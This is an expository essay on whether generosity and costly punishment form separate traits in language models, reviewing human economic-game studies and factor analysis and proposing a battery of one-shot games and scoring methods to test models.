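# Testing whether generosity and retaliation are separate traits in language models

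## Generosity, retaliation and what it means for them to be separate

Economic games are short exchanges with fixed rules in which players give, keep or destroy small sums of money or points. Economists and psychologists use them to measure what people will give up to help or harm someone else. In recent years, researchers have also tested large language models on these games by writing the rules into a prompt and recording the model's answer.

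Generosity, in these games, means giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit another player. Costly punishment means giving up some of it to reduce another player's payoff. This punishment is called retaliation when the punisher is the one who was treated badly, and third-party punishment when the punisher is an unharmed observer. People who give more are not, on the whole, the people who pay to punish, even though sharing fairly and punishing unfairness both look like caring about fairness. Whether language models show the same split is an open question.

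Whether generosity and retaliation are separate affects how well a test of one can predict the other. Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent negotiate with suppliers, and first tests it with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other has to accept. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) presents this game as a pure measure of prosociality, because the recipient cannot respond to a bad split. For the same reason, the game never shows how the agent responds to being cheated. The agent's giving score still carries some information about that response if generosity and retaliation go together, but if they are separate, the company has to test for both.

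### The games

Seven games come up repeatedly. The point values below for six of them come from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, in which Li and Shirado (2025) rewrote games from a human study as prompts.

In the dictator game, one player has 100 points, the other has none, and the first decides how many to give. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players have 100 points each and choose at the same time whether to keep them or give all 100 to the other, who receives 200. If both give, each ends with 200, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player ends with 300. The public goods game extends this to a group. Four players have 100 points each, contributions are doubled, and the total is split evenly among all four, so a player who contributes 100 gets only 50 back from that contribution. If everyone contributes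 all their points, each ends with 200, but a player who keeps all 100 while the other three contribute ends with 250.

Players in the trust game move in turn. The first sends some points, the experimenter multiplies them (usually by three), and the second decides how much to send back. If the first player sends 100, the second receives 300. Returning half leaves both with 150, and returning nothing leaves the first player with nothing. The amount the first player sends depends partly on whether they trust the second to be honest, so the amount returned is the cleaner measure of generosity. Li and Shirado used the prisoner's dilemma instead because a simultaneous choice is simpler to put in a prompt.

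The ultimatum game adds a veto to the dictator game. A proposer offers a share of 100 points, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down an offer of 20 therefore gives up 20 points, and the proposer loses 80. Researchers often ask responders for the smallest offer they would take, called the minimum acceptable offer. A higher minimum means more willingness to punish.

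The remaining two games make the punishment explicit. In Li and Shirado's version of second-party punishment, the model is told that it gave its partner 50 points, which were doubled, and that the partner gave nothing. The model now has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing. In third-party punishment, participant B takes points from participant C, gaining 30 while C loses 50. The model has lost nothing, but it can give up 6 points to remove 30 from B.

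A player who cared only about their own points in a single round would give nothing as dictator, accept any offer above zero and never spend points to punish. Generosity and punishment both depart from that baseline, which is one reason to suspect a common cause.

### What an average hides

Most studies of models in economic games report how much a model gives, or how often it punishes, on average. Averages cannot settle whether two traits are separate. The table shows four invented agents who play the dictator game and then act as responders in the ultimatum game. It lists the amount each agent gives as dictator, followed by three alternative sets of minimum acceptable offers the agents might have stated.

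| Agent | Points given | Minimum offer, unrelated to giving | Minimum offer, rising with giving | Minimum offer, falling with giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Ben | 50 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Cora | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Dev | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In all three cases, the agents are on average both generous, giving 40 points out of 100, and punitive, refusing anything below 30. Where the minimum offers are unrelated to giving, knowing that an agent gave 50 does not help predict what it will reject. In the other two cases, the amount an agent gives exactly predicts what it will reject, but the relationship is positive in one and negative in the other. The cases differ in covariance, the degree to which two scores rise and fall together across individuals, which cannot be inferred from the averages.

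A real group's overall rejection rate can hide this sort of mixture. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two large experiments in which people played both roles. Some of those who rejected offers were like Ann and shared fairly as dictators. Others were closer to Cora, spiteful players who punished without being generous themselves.

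Theorists have often left out agents like Cora, who punish but do not cooperate. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) describes a line of evolutionary models whose populations contain only selfish agents, cooperators who punish, and cooperators who do not. Removing Cora from the unrelated case above raises the correlation between giving and punishing from zero across four agents to +0.5 across the remaining three.

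Researchers assumed that cooperation and punishment went together because punishing a cheat, like cooperating, helps the whole group at the individual's expense. Someone unwilling to cooperate should therefore be unwilling to punish. Several economic models of fairness use a single number for each person to represent both tendencies. Experiments seemed to support this, since cooperators did most of the punishing. But as Weber and colleagues point out, many of those experiments measured cooperation in games where players could also punish. In such games, a selfish person may contribute out of fear of punishment, and a willing cooperator may hold back because they expect others to contribute little, so contributions are a poor guide to how willing people are to cooperate.

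### Correlation, factor and loading

Correlation puts covariance on a scale from −1 to +1. To get the covariance, we multiply each agent's distance above or below the average on one score by its distance on the other, then average the products. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, which measure how widely each score spreads, gives the correlation. In the table, every agent is 10 points above or below the average on both scores, so both standard deviations are 10. In the unrelated case, the four products are +100, −100, −100 and +100, which average to 0, so the correlation is 0. When the minimum offer rises with giving, all four products are +100, so the correlation is 100 / (10 × 10) = +1.

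A correlation of zero between one giving score and one punishment score is weak evidence that generosity and retaliation are separate traits, because two columns of random numbers would also correlate at about zero. It is more useful to test for a dissociation, which requires that giving scores correlate with one another, that punishment scores correlate with one another, and that the two sets correlate little or not at all. The first two requirements show that each set of scores reflects something stable.

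Factor analysis is the usual tool for finding such a pattern. A factor is an unobserved variable inferred from the correlations among several measured scores, and a score's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. Suppose a researcher measures dictator giving, public-goods contribution, minimum acceptable offer and second-party punishment. The two giving scores correlate at 0.64, as do the two punishment scores, but the giving scores are uncorrelated with the punishment scores. Two unrelated factors reproduce these correlations exactly if one has loadings of 0.8 on the giving scores and the other has loadings of 0.8 on the punishment scores, because the correlation between two scores that share only one factor is the product of their loadings, here 0.8 times 0.8, or 0.64.

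If all six correlations had been 0.64, one factor with a loading of 0.8 on every score would have explained them, and "concern for fairness" might be a good name for it. Real data usually fall between one factor and two uncorrelated factors. If the giving scores correlated with the punishment scores at 0.32, the best description would be two factors that correlate at 0.5 (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32). Separateness is therefore a matter of degree, and a researcher has to decide how small the correlation between the factors must be to treat them as separate.

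Analyses of this kind have already been done with language models as the individuals, though for ability rather than temperament. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics. It uses principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives positive weight to the benchmarks that dominate it, so models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. The second component is only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out computer tasks and poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's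 Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

The essay then gives two possible explanations for why one dimension dominates. A single underlying ability may drive all the scores, or the abilities may be unrelated and developers may work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Similarly, a correlation between generosity and retaliation across models could come from a single disposition, or from developers who happened to train for both.

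The choice of models also affects how strongly test results correlate. On a separate page of benchmark comparisons, Epoch AI gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (a rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not the gaps between their scores). It warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test. A sample that runs from 2019 to 2025 can therefore produce high correlations that would shrink among models released in the same year.

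### What counts as one individual

In a human study, each row of the data is a person, but language models have no equally obvious unit. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates that philosophers have proposed. One is the model itself, meaning its architecture together with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the same model behaves so differently from one context to another that it is hard to describe as having one character. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a single chip can process many conversations at once, and one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California. Beckmann and Butlin think the more promising candidates are the model as it runs within a single conversation and the personas that models adopt.

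Their question is where a mind might be located, if there is one. A statistical test can stay neutral on that, but the researcher still has to choose a unit, which is whatever counts as one individual (one row of data) in a correlation. There are three practical choices.

The most obvious test is to compare different models and see whether those that give more also punish more. Li and Shirado tested eight models from four developers, running 100 trials of each game per model. Each model still counts as one individual, because its trials are repeated measurements of the same model. Eight also slightly overstates the number of distinct models, since two of them are Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on.

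A researcher can also keep one model and vary the persona, a character or trait description in the prompt that the model is told to act out. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a minimal example, addressing the same request to divide $100 to "a generous decision maker" in one version and to "a selfish decision maker" in the other. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why such prompts can work. Pre-training, the first phase, produces a base model that has learned to predict text of all kinds and, in doing so, to simulate the many characters who appear in it. Post-training then refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. On this account, a persona prompt leads the model to simulate a different character.

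Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for stable profiles that are recognisable across contexts, and they doubt that every role a model can play qualifies. A one-word prompt may produce something much less developed than a character. We can still ask whether a change of persona that changes how much the model gives also changes how much it punishes.

The third choice is checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights from one point in training or after one fine-tune (a further round of training on a narrower set of examples). Most companies publish only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI also published the intermediate versions of the models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). These versions cover pre-training, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and post-training. In post-training, the model learns first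 from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, where it earns rewards for good responses. A researcher could play the games with each saved version and see whether generosity and retaliation shift at the same stage.

The large number of available checkpoints can mislead, because checkpoints from the same training run are not independent. The collection in *PolyPythias* (2025) covers five sizes of small language model, with ten training runs per size that start from different random seeds and 154 checkpoints per run. That makes thousands of checkpoints but only fifty runs. For most of each run, checkpoints are just 1,000 training steps apart out of 143,000, so neighbouring ones share nearly all their history.

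The relationship between generosity and retaliation can differ across the three kinds of unit. For example, the models that give most could also punish most, while within each of those models a "generous" persona gives more and punishes less.

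## The human pattern and its possible counterparts in language models

The main evidence that generosity and retaliation are separate in people comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*. They recruited 576 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each make eight decisions in economic games. Four decisions measured generosity: dictator giving, public-goods contribution, and the amounts sent and returned in the trust game. Three measured punishment: the minimum acceptable offer, second-party punishment and third-party punishment. The eighth was a bid in an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. This bid was largely unrelated to either group of decisions.

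The giving decisions correlated with one another at 0.407 on average, and the punishment decisions at 0.231. Only one of the twelve pairings of a giving decision with a punishment decision had a significant correlation. People who returned more in the trust game also spent more on second-party punishment (r = 0.15). In a sample of 576 that is unlikely to be due to chance, but one score accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the other. Both decisions respond to how the other player has just behaved, so the link may come from a habit of reciprocating. The other eleven correlations must be close to zero, because in a sample this large anything above about 0.13 would have been significant even under a strict correction for the number of pairs.

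Factor analysis produced one factor for giving and another for punishment. The minimum acceptable offer loaded weakly on the punishment factor, at 0.29, so the factor accounted for only about 8% of the variance in that score (the square of the loading). A researcher who had measured retaliation only by the minimum acceptable offer would have learned very little about the punishment factor.

### Replications

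*Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (Claessens, Sibley and colleagues, 2023) tested the preregistered two-factor prediction on 991 New Zealanders with an average age of 52. Participants played for real money against other people who were online at the same time. The games were nearly the same as in the original study, but two coordination games replaced the auction. Correlations among most giving decisions ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and those among punishment decisions ranged from 0.11 to 0.49. Correlations between giving and punishment were mostly negative or not significant.

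The New Zealand study also compared people's behaviour in the games with their scores on a questionnaire about social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. People who scored high were less generous (a standardised effect of −0.24) and slightly more punitive (+0.13). If giving and punishing both expressed a concern for fairness, the scores should have related to both in the same direction.

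A smaller study covered more games. Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017), in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, had 198 people in Leipzig make 15 kinds of decision. They dropped one game that loaded on neither factor and two whose results differed across the conditions of their experiment. The table shows the loadings of the remaining twelve.

| Decision | Cooperation factor | Punishment factor |
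|---|---|---|
| Trust game, amount sent | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Trust game, amount returned | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Donations to charity | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| Dictator giving | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Ultimatum game, amount offered | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Public-goods contribution | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Restraint in taking from a shared pool | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Helping another player through a maze | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Second-party punishment | −0.05 | 0.84 |
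| Third-party punishment | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Ultimatum game, rejections | −0.05 | 0.59 |
| Impunity game, rejections | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Every decision loads on one factor and hardly at all on the other. Ultimatum rejections load much more cleanly here than the minimum acceptable offer did in the original study, perhaps because Chierchia and colleagues counted rejections instead of asking for a single threshold. The impunity game is an odd member of the punishment group because a responder who rejects an offer loses the money, but the proposer still keeps their own share. The punishment factor therefore seems to include some willingness to pay just to express displeasure.

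Chierchia and colleagues first let the two factors correlate freely and estimated a correlation below 0.04. With 198 people, the margin of error on that estimate is at least ±0.14. Many studies do not estimate this correlation, and a common way of extracting factors forces them to be uncorrelated, so a finding of "two uncorrelated factors" may partly reflect the method. The number of factors was less clear than the table suggests, since three of the six statistical criteria favoured a third factor. Chierchia and colleagues left it out because it explained only another 5% of the variance.

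Before the games, Chierchia and colleagues told some participants that they would soon spend ten minutes with puppies, to make them feel caring, and told others that they would direct a group project, to make them feel powerful. Neither event took place. Compared with a control group, the participants expecting puppies scored 0.47 higher on the cooperation factor, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.83. Their punishment scores were 0.23 lower, but the interval ran from −0.60 to 0.13, so there may have been no effect. The participants expecting to direct a project punished more than those expecting puppies, but neither group's punishment scores differed significantly from the control group's.

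The most recent replication is a by-product of *Empathy and mentalization as mediators between childhood maltreatment and social decision-making* (Benoit, Maheux and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 327 people from Mechanical Turk, but only 138 of them correctly answered a comprehension question about every game. Among those 138, a cooperation factor explained 19.3% of the variance and a punishment factor 15.3%. The total of about 35% is close to the 33% that Chierchia and colleagues found. (The New Zealand figure was 44%, but from principal component analysis, which tends to give higher numbers.) Most of the variation between people in any one game is therefore either specific to that game or noise.

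Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, changed more of the procedure. They tested 176 people in person, with stakes more than twenty times those of the original study, and turned each game into a story. The ultimatum game, for example, became a negotiation over a winning lottery ticket. Generous decisions again formed one component, while punishment and the minimum acceptable offer formed a second. But the second component changed considerably when they added the offers people made as ultimatum proposers. It was unstable because it rested on only two punishment decisions.

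The largest study, *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017), provides the least evidence about punishment. It covers more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, but only 243 of them, all Norwegian, had a punishment score. Dictator giving and public-goods contribution correlated at 0.22 in Norway and 0.21 across the other three countries. Punishment correlated at 0.04 with dictator giving and 0.05 with public-goods contribution. The second figure comes from 95 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.25.

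Punishment in the Norwegian study was also free, so the study did not test costly punishment. Participants could reduce the payoff of whichever of three players had kept the most, and people who would do this for free are not always willing to pay for it. The punishment score did correlate at 0.27 with giving in the dictator game that the punishment was attached to. Reigstad and colleagues suggest that people who intended to punish expected others to do the same, and gave more to protect themselves.

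### Evidence that generous people punish more

*Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (Albrecht, Kube and Traxler, 2018) did find a relationship between the two behaviours. In the study, 628 people in Bonn played a public goods game without punishment and then one with it. In the second game, each person saw eleven possible sets of contributions by the other players and decided whom to punish in each, without knowing which set was real. Among conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, 55% punished people who contributed little, compared with 32% of free-riders, who contribute nothing.

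That gap corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.23, which is as large as some of the correlations among giving decisions. Weber and colleagues' objection to earlier experiments doesn't apply here, since Albrecht and colleagues measured cooperation in a game where nobody could punish. The gap may exist because conditional cooperation is not quite the same as generosity. Someone who matches what others contribute follows a rule of reciprocity, and may punish people for breaking it.

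Results from one public goods experiment show how much the measure of cooperation matters. In the experiment, 1,120 people in 16 cities played in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2025) compared punishment with contributions in the same round. The overall relationship was weak, and in many cities contributors were no more likely to punish than people who gave nothing. But people who contributed everything were more likely than non-contributors to punish non-contributors.

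Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*, used contributions from the rounds without punishment instead. This is the better test of whether the two dispositions are correlated, because fear of punishment can raise contributions in the later rounds, when punishment is possible. The average within-group correlation between contributing and punishing low contributors was −0.01 (margin of error about ±0.07).

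The strongest contrary result comes from Japan. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) combined the decisions of 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs in seven games into a single prosociality score, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. People who paid to punish as third parties scored 0.40 and people who did not scored −0.31, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. In Leipzig, by contrast, third-party punishment loaded only 0.09 on the cooperation factor. The studies differ in country, game design and scoring, and it is unclear which of these matters. Because third-party punishment and retaliation may not go together in all human populations, it would be unwise to assume that they do in language models.

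In the Tokyo data, people who rejected unfair ultimatum offers were about as prosocial as people who accepted them (0.04 against −0.03). But rejecters who also punished as third parties averaged 0.35 on prosociality, while rejecters who did not averaged −0.33. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found the same mixture of fair and spiteful punishers. A correlation of zero can mean that generosity is unrelated to rejection, or that two groups with opposite tendencies cancel out.

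Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, found something similar among 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. They designed six games in which different motives would lead to different patterns of punishment. About 43% of participants never punished anyone. Of those who did, 136 punished exactly when it made payoffs more equal, while only 11 exactly fitted a pattern of revenge, which meant punishing whoever had harmed them whenever this would hurt that person. Around 40% of participants fitted no pattern exactly. People who were more prosocial on a separate measure were more likely to be egalitarian punishers, but they were also more likely never to punish. These two tendencies have opposite effects on the correlation between generosity and punishment.

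### Shared format and confusion

The two factors might also come from how researchers ask the questions. Most giving games ask how much to hand over, and most punishment games ask how much to spend on taking something away. People who answer similar-looking questions in similar ways would produce two clusters of correlated scores even if they had no stable traits. The New Zealand study by Claessens and colleagues tested for this by adding factors for the measurement method, and the cooperation and punishment factors remained. Rostovtseva and colleagues used varied stories, which also makes shared wording a less likely explanation.

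A more specific worry is that players who don't understand the punishment option may use it on everyone, so that confusion alone would make the punishment scores correlate. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who often punished low contributors also tended to punish high contributors (an average correlation of 0.29), as confused players might. But players punished low contributors at 46% of opportunities, high contributors at 18% and those at the group's median at 8%. Indiscriminate punishers would have targeted all three about equally often.

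Eriksson and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 160 people, in which another group member sometimes decided how much of a player's money to contribute. Some participants had punished only low contributors in the ordinary game, so they seemed to be defending cooperation. In the new game, 60% of these participants at least once punished the person deciding for them for contributing too much of their money. They had evidently understood the game, but they were not using punishment to help the group.

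The other studies also give reasons to doubt that confusion explains the pattern. The New Zealand analysis adjusted for how well people understood the games, and Benoit and colleagues found two factors among people who had answered every comprehension question correctly. The human studies cannot rule out that the factors are specific to anonymous games played with an experimenter's money. That would limit what the factors show about generosity in ordinary life, but it matters less for a comparison in which people and language models play the same games.

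### Four possible patterns in language models

The original correlation of about 0.4 among giving decisions is probably too high a benchmark, since the larger and more varied samples gave values nearer 0.2. Correlations between giving and retaliation were usually close to zero. Language models could reproduce this pattern, but at least three others are possible.

To compare them, suppose that a researcher has the four scores from the earlier example, two for giving and two for punishment.

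Models learn from human writing, so they might inherit the human pattern. If so, separate factors would underlie giving and punishment, and a generous model would be neither more nor less likely than others to retaliate.

Alternatively, a single norm-following factor could raise both generosity and retaliation, as researchers once assumed it did in people. A model that has learned norms of fairness might share equally and penalise players who do not. Models that follow those norms more closely would then score higher on all four measures.

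A single payoff-maximising factor could also lower both generosity and retaliation, since a player who cares only about points neither gives nor punishes. Two studies give some reason to expect this. In Li and Shirado's experiments, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave less and punished less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), they contributed less and were less willing to join groups whose members could sanction one another.

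Finally, language models may have no stable structure. A model's answer might depend on the wording of each game, so its score in one game would not help predict its score in another.

The table gives the correlations that each pattern predicts, using loadings of 0.8 wherever a factor affects a score.

| Pattern | Loadings on giving scores | Loadings on punishment scores | Giving with giving | Punishment with punishment | Giving with punishment |
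|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, as in people | +0.8 on the first factor | +0.8 on the second factor | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| One norm-following factor | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One payoff-maximising factor | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No stable structure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human pattern and the absence of structure both predict a zero in the last column and differ only in the two columns before it. Norm-following and payoff-maximising predict the same correlations in every column, because each correlation is a product of two loadings and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. Testing more models or adding more games of the same kind would not distinguish norm-following from payoff-maximising.

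Three hypothetical models illustrate why. The first gives 50 points as dictator and refuses any offer below 40, the second gives 25 and refuses offers below 20, and the third gives nothing and accepts everything. Researchers could interpret the same numbers as showing that the first model follows norms most closely or that the third maximises its payoff most consistently.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a task in which norms and payoffs do not conflict in the usual way. In a later round of the New Zealand study, Claessens and colleagues had people place 30 balls in two buckets. Each ball earned one point in bucket A and two in bucket B, but the instructions gave a rule to use bucket A. A norm-follower would use A and a payoff-maximiser would use B. Both explanations therefore predict that the models that give most will also follow the rule most, so this task would not distinguish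 between them.

If both buckets paid the same, models that give more because they follow norms should still obey the rule more often, whereas a payoff-maximiser would have no reason to prefer either bucket. A researcher could also pay players to punish cheats instead of charging them to do it. The models that give least should then punish most if payoff-maximising explains the differences between models, whereas the most generous models should still punish most if norm-following explains them.

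A negative correlation between giving and punishment would fit none of the four patterns. It would suggest a single factor, niceness, that makes a model give more and punish less. Niceness could also help produce the human pattern without separate traits of generosity and retaliation. Suppose models differ in payoff-maximising, which has loadings of −0.57 on all four scores, and in niceness, which has loadings of +0.57 on giving and −0.57 on punishment. If the two factors are unrelated, their contributions to each correlation add up. Each factor contributes 0.32 to the correlation between the two giving scores, for a total of 0.64, and the punishment scores also correlate at 0.64. For a giving score and a punishment score, the contributions are +0.32 and −0.32, which cancel. These correlations match the first row of the table.

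Deliberately changing one disposition can help decide between these accounts. Making players more generous should not change how much they punish if generosity is a separate trait, but should make them punish less if the underlying trait is niceness. The puppy experiment was too small to tell. Giving rose by 0.47, and the confidence interval for the change in punishment included both zero and a fall of the same size.

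## Choosing the games and scoring them

A researcher cannot test any of these accounts with only one giving game and one punishment game. The battery needs at least three scores of each kind, because it takes three to work out how strongly each one loads on a factor. If dictator giving and public-goods contributions correlate at 0.40, for example, their loadings could be 0.8 and 0.5, or both could be about 0.63. If a third giving score correlates at 0.48 with dictator giving and at 0.30 with contributions, the squared loading of dictator giving is 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64. Dictator giving therefore loads at 0.8, contributions at 0.5 and the third score at 0.6.

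With only two scores per factor, researchers can sometimes use the correlations between giving and punishment to help estimate the factors. But those correlations are close to zero if generosity and retaliation are separate, so this method fails in the case the researcher wants to detect.

### A recommended battery

The battery below has three generosity scores and four punishment scores. In the last three games, the model can give up 10 points to remove 10, 30 or 50 from the other player, and each prompt offers only one of these amounts.

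| Decision | Set-up | What varies between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator giving | The model has 100 points and the other player has none | Each point given is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the recipient |
| Public-goods contribution | Four players have 100 points each, and contributions are doubled and split evenly | Nothing |
| Trust-game return | The other player sent 50 points, which became 150, and the model decides how many to return | Nothing |
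| Ultimatum rejection | The other player offers part of 100 points | Offers of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 |
| Punishing a thief | Both players start with 100 points, and the other player can take some of the model's | 0, 10, 20 or 40 points taken, at three prices |
| Punishing a free-rider | A public goods game in which the rules fix the model's contribution, and those of two other players, at 50 | The fourth player contributes 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, at three prices |
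| Third-party punishment | One player can take points from another, and the model holds as many points as the victim has left | 0, 10, 20 or 40 points taken, at three prices |

That makes 49 prompts, so even 100 repetitions of each come to only 4,900 short answers per model.

The battery uses games from the human studies so that the models' results can be compared with the human pattern. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* reports much the same two groups of decisions as the Leipzig study. People's offers as ultimatum proposers belong to the giving group, but the battery leaves them out because a selfish proposer may offer more just to avoid a rejection.

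The trust-game return is the weakest of the three generosity scores because it was linked with second-party punishment in the original human study. Researchers who care more about separating generosity from punishment than about matching that study could reasonably use a donation to charity instead.

The test uses four punishment scores so that three measures of retaliation remain if third-party punishment turns out to measure something other than retaliation, as it did among Yamagishi and colleagues' participants in Tokyo.

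Models can contribute any amount to the public good because all-or-nothing choices produce scores that differ too little between models to correlate with other measures. When Li and Shirado offered only those two options, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) in 99 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in all 100.

Every game is one-shot, meaning that the players meet only once. In a repeated game, a purely selfish player may give to earn cooperation later, or punish to deter, so the score depends on how far ahead a model plans. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous and exploitative opponents. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous opponents. The gap rose to 80 points when the researchers added one sentence saying that the best move for a single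 round may not bring the highest total.

The budget for punishing also has to be separate from the budget for giving. If a model played the dictator game and then used its remaining points to punish, a generous model would have fewer points to spend, and the two scores would correlate negatively for that reason alone. Each decision therefore needs a new conversation and a new stock of points.

A subtler version of this problem appears in Li and Shirado's second-party punishment game, where a model that would have given nothing has to respond as if it had been generous. In the theft game, as in the experiments by Claessens and colleagues, the other player can take points regardless of what the model is inclined to do. In the free-rider game, the rules set the model's contribution.

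The third-party game uses the same numbers as the theft game for a similar reason. A common pattern among Claessens and colleagues' participants was to punish only when the thief had robbed somebody else. These participants may have cared about social norms, but theft in the third-party game also left the largest gap in payoffs, 40 pence, so the researchers could not tell which explained the punishment. In the recommended version, a theft of 20 points leaves the model with 80 and the thief with 120, whether the model is the victim or an observer.

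### Why defection is a poor measure of retaliation

Defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma isn't costly punishment, though researchers often treat it as retaliation when the other player has just defected. With the usual payoffs, a player who defects gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting earns more points in that round either way, so a greedy player and a vengeful one make the same choice. Taking retaliation scores from existing studies of the game would be much easier, but those scores could reflect greed instead.

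The scoring also causes problems. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on ten repeated cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Its retaliation rate is the probability of defecting after the opponent has defected. Its reciprocity index is the rate of cooperation after the opponent cooperates minus the rate after the opponent defects. The table applies both measures to two of the tested models and to a hypothetical program that always defects.

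| Player | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Retaliation rate | Reciprocity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 1.1 points |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano have almost the same retaliation rate, and the program that ignores its opponent has the highest rate of the three. The rate cannot distinguish a model that stops cooperating when its opponent cheats from a model that never cooperated.

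The reciprocity index fixes this but creates a new problem. A model can withdraw only the cooperation it was offering, so the index can never exceed the rate of cooperation after cooperation. GPT-5 Nano could not have scored above 2.1 points even if it had stopped cooperating entirely after being cheated. A model has to be cooperative to get a high score, which forces a positive link between measured retaliation and generosity.

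Generosity and retaliation can look like nearly the same trait or nearly unrelated ones in the same data, depending on how retaliation is scored, and neither conclusion is safe. Across all 25 models, cooperation after cooperation correlates at 0.97 with the index but at less than 0.2 with the retaliation rate.

The correlation of 0.97 is almost entirely a result of arithmetic. Across the models, the rate of cooperation after cooperation has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, while the rate of cooperation after defection has one of only 7. Subtracting the second rate from the first therefore gives a score that varies across models in very close to the same way as the first rate. Even if the two rates were uncorrelated, standard deviations of that size would produce a correlation of 0.97 between the first rate and the difference.

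Jung and colleagues' "conditional cooperation drop" compares the model's cooperation rate after both players cooperated with its rate after it cooperated and the opponent did not. This comparison is cleaner because the model's own last move is the same in both cases, but the drop has the same ceiling, since it cannot exceed the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation.

Dividing the drop in cooperation by its starting level would remove the ceiling. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) does this when measuring how far public-goods contributions fall over ten rounds, because a high first contribution leaves more room to fall. The same calculation on Affonso's figures gives a 95% drop for Claude Opus 4.6 and a 52% drop for GPT-5 Nano. But the GPT-5 Nano figure is based on only about 22 cooperative choices in 1,043 rounds and 24 in 2,359, and a model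 that never cooperated would have no score. Dividing also wouldn't make a model give up any payoff to defect.

### Provocations, controls and prices

Every model should face the same provocations. Scripted opponents don't guarantee this, because many scripts respond to what the model does. Tit-for-tat, one of Affonso's 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma, copies the model's last move, so a model that defects faces a defection in the next round. Models that play one another also influence their opponents' moves. In Affonso's reciprocity analysis, GPT-5 Nano's opponents had cooperated before 31% of its decisions, and Gemini 3 Flash's opponents before 62%. In a one-shot game, the researcher can give every model the same provocation by writing the other player's move into the prompt.

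The battery varies the offence from none to serious, because two models that both punish a theft of 40 points may differ over a theft of 10. The ultimatum game needs a separate prompt for each offer, partly because a model's stated minimum may not match the offers it rejects. Separate prompts also match the design of the human study in which rejections loaded most cleanly on the punishment factor.

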